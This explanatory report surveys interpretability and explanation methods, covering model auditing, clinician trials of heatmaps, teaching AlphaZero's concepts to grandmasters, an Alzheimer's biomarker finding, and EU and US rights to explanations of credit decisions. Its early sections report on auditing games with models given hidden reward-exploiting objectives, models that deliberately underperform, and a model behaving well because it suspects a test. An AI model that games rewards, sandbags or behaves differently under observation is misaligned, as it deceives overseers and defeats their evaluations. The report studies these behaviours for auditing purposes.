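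CHIVE's questions also stand in for harder ones. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens, so engineers don't need a tool to predict the result. Developers most want these tools for questions that an edit cannot answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it secretly suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on checkable questions is a bad sign for uncheckable ones. This seems right, but they tested only tools that read activations, and they did not let the agents alter anything inside the model, since that would come close to running the experiment. Circuits or interventions might have done better. The readers were again AI agents, so it remains unclear how much an engineer would learn from the same output.

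### Where findings have helped

People have succeeded at this kind of work. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 auditing game in which Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how training rewarded it. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it. Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, especially since the game also produced some of the prompting methods that did well on AuditBench. In another 2025 game, *Auditing games for sandbagging*, investigators who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed. Prompting is therefore not always enough, though this result does not show that reading the models' internals would be.

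The clearest measured gains come from cleaning up training data. Orgad and colleagues cite 2017 work in which Koh and Liang estimated how much each training example influenced a model's errors, used this to find wrongly labelled examples, and improved accuracy. They also cite a 2025 study by Agia and colleagues, which used similar estimates to find harmful demonstrations in robots' training data. Robots trained on only 33% of the original data matched or beat the best earlier results. A fair test would also need to compare this method with a filter that needs less computation and discards as much data. Still, an engineer with a list of bad examples knows what to do with it and can measure whether deleting them helped, which she could not do with attribution maps of mislabelled photographs.

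Debugging successes are harder to credit to a particular tool. Natural-language autoencoders led Anthropic's researchers to the badly translated training data that made Claude answer in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues described that behaviour to two older Claude models, without mentioning the cause, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses. One model included the right cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six. Results for three other published successes were similar. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have influenced their wording. But if a cause is that easy to guess, the tool is mainly useful for prompting an investigation, and Anthropic's researchers still had to find the faulty data to be sure.

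### What to hand an engineer

An engineer who receives a finding must decide whether to change the model, its data or the software around it. Orgad and colleagues advise researchers to specify who can act on a finding, how, and where it applies, and to include code or explicit instructions. For an engineer, this means starting with a case she can reproduce, including the exact input, the model version and how often the behaviour occurs, because a single odd response from a language model may never happen again.

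A developer also needs to know which intervention changes the behaviour, and to see a similar one that does not. CHIVE's experiments cost about $2 per behaviour in fees for the investigating model, so lack of time is a poor reason to make a causal claim without an experiment. The report should state how well a simpler remedy works, because the developer will otherwise try that first. It should also predict what a fix will do, so that she can tell if the diagnosis was wrong.

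Suppose a bank's language model reads application letters, and an attribution highlights the name of a branch. The map alone could be a false alarm. An invented report that the engineer could use might read:

> The current model refuses the attached letter in 28 of 30 runs, and in 3 of 30 if we delete "Branch 17" from the letterhead and change nothing else. When we added "Branch 17" to 200 letters from other branches that the model had approved, it refused 46 of them, and it still refused 30 when we instructed it to ignore branch names. Adding "Branch 12" instead led to one refusal. The model now refuses 37% of applications from Branch 17. If you remove branch names before it reads the letters, we expect that to fall to about 18%, with almost no change at other branches. The attached script repeats every test.

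The prediction comes from the second test, in which the name turned 46 of 200 approvals, or 23%, into refusals. If it has the same effect on letters from Branch 17 and never turns a refusal into an approval, then

refusal rate after the fix = (0.37 − 0.23) ÷ (1 − 0.23) = 0.18

If the rate stays near 37% after the fix, the branch name was not the main cause. The model may be inferring the branch from something else in the letters, such as a local postcode, and the engineer can test that next with the same script.

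## Giving findings to doctors, scientists and other experts

A doctor usually cannot change a model, but she may have information about her patient that the model lacks. An explanation can help her decide whether to follow the model's advice. It can also teach her a pattern that the model has found, if nobody in her field knew about it. Researchers have tested explanations of models' medical advice many times, with mostly disappointing results. Few have tried to teach experts what a model has learned. Those results are more encouraging, but they come from very small samples.

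### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten doctors at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked the intensive care doctors to imagine that a model had predicted that a patient might have a cardiac arrest within minutes, which the doctor had not suspected. They asked the emergency doctors to imagine that a model had ranked a patient who seemed well as urgent.

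The doctors wanted explanations mainly to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They asked which input variables had driven a prediction, both for the patient in question and for patients in general, so that they could compare these with their own judgment. They accepted lower accuracy if they knew why the model fell short, for instance because it had no information about a patient's history.

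Doctors in intensive care wanted to see the change in the patient's condition that had led to the prediction. Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that counterfactual explanations, a popular form, would overload these doctors. Another popular form, showing similar past patients, seemed useful for working out a difficult diagnosis but not in an emergency. Two patients with the same outcome may also have reached it in very different ways.

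They also wanted to know how certain the model was. Some suggested hiding uncertain predictions, since hospital staff already get so many alarms that they start to ignore them. Explanations that state the obvious can add to this problem. Highlighting a patient's age doesn't help if the doctor would do the same at any age, and neither does sounding an alarm about someone already on the way to surgery.

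An invented alert that meets most of these requests might read:

> The patient is at high risk of cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes. Of the last 50 alerts at this level, 31 came before an arrest or emergency treatment. Since 14:10, systolic blood pressure has fallen from 95 to 70 and heart rate has risen from 110 to 148. The model has no information about drugs given in the past hour. A loose pressure sensor can produce the same fall in blood pressure, so it is worth checking first.

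The last sentence may be the most useful, because it gives the doctor a check that takes seconds and could show that the alert is wrong.

The ten doctors were a convenience sample, most knew something about machine learning in medicine, and they were imagining tools they had not used. The experiment with plates of food also found that people can prefer explanations that help them less. These doctors asked for the input variables, which attributions provide, but in trials AI advice with attributions has helped little more than AI advice alone.

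### Whether to explain individual diagnoses

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that hospitals should not rely on explanations for decisions about individual patients. They think current methods are unlikely to fulfil any of supporters' hopes for a single patient: that explanations will make staff trust AI, reveal how it reaches its conclusions and reduce bias. They recommend testing models thoroughly instead, on data like the data used to build them and on data from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explanations.

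Other critics reached similar conclusions. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports Babic and colleagues' argument that adding explanations to an opaque model gives people a false impression of understanding it, which they call "ersatz understanding". Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a 2022 study that found heatmaps on medical images too unreliable to confirm a model's decision about an individual patient.

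In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to seven criticisms, including one from Ghassemi and colleagues. As they describe it, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model in general, but argue that a doctor often cannot tell whether the explanation for a single case makes sense, so she falls back on intuition.

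Cinà and colleagues answer that this applies mostly to images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so if a heatmap highlights a kidney, nobody can tell whether the model has recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. But each entry in a health record has a clear meaning, so if an explanation singles out a patient's glucose level and body-mass index, a doctor can consider whether they are sensible reasons for the prediction. She can also report explanations that look wrong, and several such reports might reveal a fault in the whole model.

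Cinà and colleagues also argue that developers don't have to choose between testing a model and explaining it. Developers could use explanations to discard a medically implausible model before paying for a trial, or to decide which patient characteristics the trial's groups should share. Critics point out that doctors prescribe effective drugs that nobody fully understands. Cinà and colleagues instead compare AI with X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because somebody has to understand how the machines can fail.

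Both sides agree that a model needs thorough testing whether or not it comes with explanations. The philosopher Grote proposes avoiding part of the dispute by building medical models that people can interpret from the start. Where that is impractical, the two sides disagree mainly about whether doctors can catch a model's mistakes by reading its explanations. The reply about health records shows that a doctor has something to check, but not that she will check it or draw the right conclusion. "Glucose raised the risk" could mislead her in the same way that "income: −10" could mislead a loan applicant.

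### Heatmaps from a biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan then ran a large American trial with clinicians to test whether such a review protects patients from a biased model. They published the results in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023.

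The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 states. Each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

According to MDedge, clinicians saw the first two cases without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and the other 231, the control group, to see the predictions alone.

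One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the model's heatmaps, highlighting the collarbones, ribs and spine. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, and bone density is a sign of age, so the heatmap was a strong clue that something was wrong. The accurate model's heatmaps highlighted relevant parts of the lungs.

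Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

When the model was biased, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial does not show that heatmaps were useless. At the top of that range, heatmaps would have recovered more than half of the loss, but clinicians would still have done about four points worse than they did without AI.

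Clinicians saw all the cases without AI first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the figures in the table. This matters less for the comparison between clinicians with and without heatmaps, because both groups saw the cases in the same order.

For a hospital, the balance depends on how often a model's predictions are biased. If these estimates held in practice, predictions with heatmaps would help more than they harmed as long as the share of sound predictions exceeded

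9.1 ÷ (9.1 + 4.4) = 67%

Predictions alone would need a share of 80%. The gap between these two figures is too uncertain to count as evidence for heatmaps, but both show how much harm bias does. A hospital would probably gain more by testing for bias in advance, for instance by comparing the model's predictions for older and younger patients who do not have pneumonia.

Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both what a heatmap is meant to communicate and what this particular one shows. A clinician who saw bright collarbones on the heatmap had to realise that the model was using them, connect bone density with age, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. She could have skipped all three steps if she had been told, "This model gives almost everyone over 80 a high probability of pneumonia", though the trial did not test this.

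### Trials with specialists

Even specialists may gain little from an explanation beyond the model's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap added. The prediction clearly helped, but the heatmap's extra 0.8 points, about seven of the 875 readings, could be due to chance.

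The review judged only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) to have a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 118 people rated counterfactual explanations of images higher than two kinds of attribution for understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and these results are their ratings of the explanations, not decisions they made using them.

Some studies report clearer benefits, but the choice of cases matters. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so even a meaningless explanation could have raised accuracy. The researchers acknowledge the problem and recommend that future studies include different kinds of error.

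*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used false explanations as a control, which other trials could copy. Doctors chose an insulin dose alone, then saw the AI's dose, and then saw an explanation. In ten cases, without the doctors' knowledge, the researchers made the explanation false by shuffling the contributions attributed to the input variables. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to describe a rare but plausible patient. If false explanations affect doctors' doses and confidence in the same way as real ones, the doctors can hardly be using the content of the explanations.

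Explanations also take time to study, which accuracy figures don't measure. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (April 2026) examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency as well as their accuracy, their opinions of the AI and how it fits into their work. Suppose the neurosurgeons' extra 0.8 points were a real effect and each heatmap took 20 seconds to study (an invented figure). Specialists would then spend about 42 minutes studying 125 heatmaps for each additional correct reading. That could be worthwhile for a brain tumour, but perhaps not for a routine eye test. A hospital can't make this choice from a trial that records only accuracy.

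### Finding something to teach in AlphaZero

Teaching is a different task, because the expert wants to improve at her own work and may not have the model to consult afterwards. The best-documented attempt is in chess. AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

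AlphaZero has a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure, which explores possible continuations. To check whether there was anything new to find, the researchers first ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. They counted how many independent directions the activations covered, as a rough measure of the number of concepts. At the 19th layer, the activations covered 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. AlphaZero's positions themselves were no more varied (728 directions against 730), so the difference must have come from how the network represented them.

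They then collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. The last things the stronger version had learned were likely to be difficult, and perhaps unknown to people.

For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They treated a concept as a list of weights *v*, most of them zero, which gives each position a score when multiplied by the network's activation *z*. The method looks for weights such that

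*v* · *z*(preferred line, move *t*) > *v* · *z*(rejected line, move *t*) for every move *t*

The method searches for something that is more present throughout the plan AlphaZero chose than throughout the plan it rejected. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

This produced many candidates, including well-known ideas and patterns that fitted a single position, so the researchers then tested which ones could be taught. For each candidate, they looked for other positions that met the same condition, called prototypes. They chose an early version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in less than a fifth of these prototypes, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

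The copy trained on prototypes improved faster on its concept than the copy trained on random positions, but it also improved more on random positions. This suggests that prototypes were better teaching material in general, and that only part of the benefit came from learning a specific concept.

The last filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining *v* from the main directions in human games, and then from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if the reconstruction from human games had the larger error, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters.

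### What the grandmasters learned

The researchers gave the grandmasters no names or descriptions for the concepts. Each player first solved four puzzles, made from prototypes, for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations before solving new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

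In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The resulting position differs only in that pawn, whose advance weakens the black king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster found none of the four solutions for this concept at first, and two of four after studying AlphaZero's play.

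All four players improved:

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Second | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Third | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as six percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16. Together the players solved 13 puzzles before and 24 after. Of the 13 concepts, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

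Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept is treated as one observation, however, their own counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the gain less certain than reported.

A bigger weakness is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, the players may have learned only to distrust the natural move, which would help with any puzzle chosen because AlphaZero's move was hard to find. The researchers raise this possibility but think grandmasters are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for unusual ideas. Puzzle difficulty also varied, and each player saw different concepts, so the second set could have been easier by chance.

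The experiment with the early version of AlphaZero suggests a control. Half of the players could study solutions from one concept and half from another, before everyone solved new puzzles on both. If each group improved more on the concept it had studied, a general lesson about distrusting natural moves could not explain the difference. Four world champions are too few for this test, and Schut and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept. Strong club players would be easier to recruit, though they might need more help than solved examples provide.

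### From a blood test to the length of DNA fragments

Scientists also want to learn from models, but they have no answer key like AlphaZero's moves to check what they learn. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease they had found by examining a model. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the work.

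The model, Pleiades, has seven billion parameters. Prima Mente trained it on human DNA sequences and methylation, the small chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente also built a classifier on top of Pleiades that uses loose fragments of DNA in the blood to predict whether somebody has Alzheimer's. It trained the classifier on samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

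The researchers expected methylation to be the main signal, because earlier work had linked it to the disease. They trained simple probes on Pleiades' last layer and found that the layer accurately represented both the methylation and the length of a fragment. Because information can be present in a model without affecting its output, they then trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the classification. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

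This gave them a claim they could test without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of unusually short fragments, for each of 354 regions of the genome, which produced 2,478 candidate variables. They repeatedly resampled the 81 people and kept the 11 variables that were informative in at least 90 of 100 rounds. They then put those variables into a logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted inputs to estimate a probability.

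They tested the formula on 25 people from a separate group of patients and volunteers, and did the same for formulas based on two signals that other researchers had proposed. The scores measure how well each formula ranks people with Alzheimer's above people without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Measurements used | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
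| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The combined formula scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general.

Fragment length did best of the three single signals, but the intervals overlap widely, so the order could change with more people. Halving the width of the intervals would take roughly four times as many people, or about 100. The formula may also rely on differences in how clinics collected or stored the blood. Goodfire acknowledges both problems and reported that tests on larger groups were under way.

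Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire develops interpretability tools and benefits if they appear to produce discoveries, and Prima Mente built the model. The most useful outside check would be an independent laboratory measuring fragment lengths in new blood samples. It could do this without access to Pleiades or relying on Goodfire's claims about the model's internals.

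Interpretability's contribution is harder to establish. Researchers were already using fragment length to look for cancer, so a biologist might have tried it for Alzheimer's without examining a model's internals. Goodfire claims only that the method helps scientists choose which of many hypotheses to test first. Supporting that claim would require comparing how often hypotheses from a model and hypotheses from experts hold up when tested on new patients.

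### Why some knowledge transfers

The biologists received a finding in terms they already used. They can measure fragment length, and they know why certain lengths matter. One is 167 base pairs, the usual length of the DNA wrapped around a single protein spool in the cell plus the short stretch that links it to the next. Pleiades' representation of length had a distinctive shape around this value. Grandmasters likewise read sequences of moves easily. But the clinicians in Jabbour's trial had to translate a pattern of colours into a statement about age before they could use their medical knowledge.

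The grandmasters also had examples to practise on. Participants in most trials of AI advice get neither practice nor feedback on outcomes. A hospital could show its doctors old X-rays on which a model had failed, with heatmaps and confirmed diagnoses, and then test whether they recognise the same failure in new patients. This seems worth trying, but the chess study is only weak evidence that it would work, because world champions are unusually good at learning from examples.

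Finally, both findings led to claims that people could check without trusting the explanation. A chess player can test an idea by playing it out, and a laboratory can measure DNA. Even if Goodfire had misread Pleiades' internal features, fragment length could still predict Alzheimer's. A faithful account of Pleiades would also not help biologists if the model had learned a quirk of the data. Faithfulness therefore matters less here, as with the routes through the mazes, although a misreading would still waste a laboratory's time.

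No experiment has varied these conditions separately. They can conflict, because a finding that fits an expert's existing concepts may not be very new. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another chess model that plays at grandmaster level. The model's early layers represented human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. If the deeper layers hold most of what people don't yet know, existing words may not describe it.

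Schut and colleagues taught chess concepts through examples, but could describe them only roughly. They summarised one as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and said it was not clear what the puzzles for another had in common. A chess player can use an idea without being able to define it, but a biologist who had learned to recognise Alzheimer's samples this way would have to work out what she was responding to before another laboratory could test it.

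## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Someone refused a loan or a benefit because of a model usually hears about it afterwards, whereas a doctor can question a model's advice before anyone acts on it. The person refused also cannot run the model and may know nothing about statistics. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell write in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that an explanation could help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, or tell her what would have to change for her to get a different result.

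An explanation that serves one of these purposes can leave out what another requires. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes a Dutch scandal in which the tax authorities used a model to look for childcare benefit fraud. The model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities told wrongly flagged families to pay the money back. "Your second nationality counted against you" would not help a parent plan her next application, since she can hardly change her nationality, but it would be the most important thing to know if she wanted to contest the accusation.

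### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the European Union's highest court, the CJEU. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company challenged the order, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling,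 nevertheless decided that the company had done enough. CK went to court again, and the Austrian judges asked the CJEU what she was entitled to.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

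The CJEU did not adopt this list, but held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. She had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says she also had to be able to understand how the company had used them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The company had to explain the calculation even if it was complex.

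The GDPR generally lets people respond to a fully automated decision and contest it, and the court reasoned that they cannot do so properly without understanding the reasons for it. The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation has to be faithful. If the operator had refused CK based on a different profile from the one Dun & Bradstreet showed her, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the two differed.

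The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This describes a counterfactual explanation, though the judgment does not use the term or require such an explanation.

The company could not withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. It had to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the competing interests and decide how much CK should see. Austria's rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access was therefore incompatible with EU law. Showing the information to the authority or a court allows it to compare the explanation with the model, but only if a case reaches it. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK won in Austria, and the Austrian court still had to apply the ruling.

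Counterfactual explanations also reveal some of a company's secrets. Suppose the invented applicant, who scored 50 when she needed 60, learns that either €5,000 more income or ten more years at her address would have got her the loan. She can work out that the bank counts each year at an address the same as €500 of income. With enough letters like hers, a competitor could reconstruct the bank's simple formula, though a model with hundreds of input variables would be much harder to copy.

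### Who owes the explanation

Often one company calculates the score and another refuses the customer, as in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the decisions.

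If the CJEU had accepted this argument, OQ might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision it had not made, and the lender would generally not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. According to the German court, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The GDPR prohibits such automated decisions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

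The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer seriously reconsiders each application, applicants may not have this right.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers more of these cases. According to the European Parliament's summary, consumers can ask for a person to intervene whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing. Article 18, in the copy published by Lawplayer, entitles them to a clear explanation of the assessment from the lender, including its logic and risks. They can also give their own view and ask for a review. A directive takes effect through national laws, which countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). As of December 2026, the right is only weeks old and may not yet apply in a country that missed the deadline.

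Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation in areas beyond credit. It covers decisions that significantly affect them and rest on the output of a listed high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right applies even if a person makes the final decision, and that the organisation using the system, not its supplier, must provide the explanation. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so it should matter more to job applicants than to borrowers.

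Article 86 of the AI Act seems to be formally in force, but it is doubtful whether anybody can rely on it before 2 December 2027. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* makes the Act generally applicable from 2 August 2026 and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed uses. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* counts the rules that classify a system as high-risk among those postponed.

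Even after that date, the AI Act will apply to older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. An employer that keeps using the same recruitment system may never owe a rejected applicant an explanation under Article 86.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific, principal reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. The lender can include the reasons in the notice of refusal or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. Telling her only that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

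A lender does not have to explain to an applicant how or why a factor counted against her. The sample form that accompanies Regulation B lists reasons such as "length of residence" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". An applicant given the second reason might realize that the lender has her income wrong, but she would not learn how much income she needed.

The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose the reasons in several ways, including comparing each part of the applicant's score with the average for all applicants or for people who only just passed. Suppose people who narrowly pass the invented bank's test have on average an income of €32,000, 0.6 missed payments and seven years at their address, for a score of 62. The applicant has an income of €30,000, one missed payment and five years at their address.

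| Compared with | Income | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −20 | −9 | −3 |
| Applicants who only just passed | −4 | −6 | −2 |

The main reason is income under the first comparison and the missed payment under the second. Both methods are acceptable, so a lender could follow the rules and still choose the reason an applicant is less likely to dispute.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders that the duty to give specific reasons applies even when their model is too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that lenders could not tick the closest reason on the sample form if it did not reflect the real one. The bureau can withdraw this guidance, but the duty would remain because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

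The table sets out the position in December 2026.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can ask for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Fully automated decisions with serious effects, including scores that lenders rely on heavily | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | In force |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Consumer credit assessments that involve automated processing | A clear explanation from the lender, and a review | National laws due to apply since 20 November 2026 |
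| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on listed high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applicable, but the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit refusals, however the lender made them | Specific principal reasons | In force |

### Finding the nearest approval

To produce the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested, a company has to search for the nearest altered data *c* that would have changed the decision. With *x* again standing for the applicant's data and *f* for the model's score, Wachter and colleagues have a program minimise

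*d*(*x*, *c*) + *λ* × (*f*(*c*) − target score)²

The first term keeps the altered data close to the real data, and the second penalises a score that misses the target. The number *λ* sets the balance between them, and the program increases it until the altered score is close enough to the target. The company can do this without revealing the model's internals to the applicant.

Euros, missed payments and years have no common unit, so the company also has to choose how to measure the distance, *d*. One solution is to divide each change by the variable's typical spread and add up the results. Suppose the spreads are €10,000, half a missed payment and four years. An extra €5,000 of income is a distance of 0.5, removing the missed payment is 2, and ten more years at her address is 2.5. The nearest approval is the one with €5,000 more income.

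If the program squares each distance before adding them up, it gets a smaller total by changing everything slightly. The nearest approved case then has €4,235 more income, 0.08 fewer missed payments and about four more months at the same address. It also scores 60, but nobody can have 0.08 fewer missed payments. Wachter and colleagues preferred the unsquared distance, partly because it tends to change only a few variables, which makes the explanation shorter.

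A single counterfactual explanation can make it seem, wrongly, that there is only one way to get the loan. Showing several reduces this problem, as long as they differ in ways that matter to the applicant. Prajescu and Confalonieri also describe semi-factual explanations, which identify facts that could have been different without affecting the result. For example, the bank could tell the applicant that it would still have refused her on a salary of €34,000. She would then know not to reapply after a pay rise that took her to that amount or less.

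### Whether she can act on it

An explanation of what would have changed the decision is not necessarily advice. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to get a different decision from a fixed model by changing things that are in her power. Their method searches only for changes that the person could make. It can require missed payments to be a whole number, for instance. In general form, the problem is to

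minimise cost(*x*, *c*) subject to *f*(*c*) ≥ 60 and *c* being within her reach

Sometimes a search for a way to get a refused loan applicant approved finds none. A lender can run the same search before launching a model to count how many of the people the model would refuse have no way to get approved.

It is harder to judge how difficult each change would be for the applicant than to list the possible changes. For the invented applicant, earning an extra €5,000 would mean a pay rise of a sixth. That might be easy for a nurse about to finish her training and impossible for someone who cares for a parent and cannot work longer hours. The bank usually doesn't know about such circumstances, so it would do better to offer her several options than to calculate which one is easiest for her.

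One change can also cause another. The applicant's best chance of a higher salary may be in a different town, but moving would reset her years at an address to zero. The next table shows what could happen if she tried to follow the bank's advice.

| What happens | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She earns €35,000 and reapplies at once from the same address | 60 | Approved |
| She moves for a job that pays €35,000 | 55 | Refused |
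| She earns €34,500 and reapplies from the same address after a year | 60 | Approved |
| She earns €35,000, but the bank now gives 1.9 points per €1,000 of income instead of 2 | 56.5 | Refused |

In the second row, she would have needed a salary of €37,500. A method that changes one input variable and keeps the others constant cannot be used to warn her about this. The bank would have to model how the variables affect each other, which requires knowledge that the credit model does not contain.

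The last row shows why advice can stop working after an update. The nearest approval lies right at the threshold, so even a small change to the model can turn it into a refusal. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) found that retraining a model on data from later periods, from other places, or with errors corrected could invalidate the advice. They also proved a trade-off between keeping advice easy to follow and making it likely to remain valid after an update.

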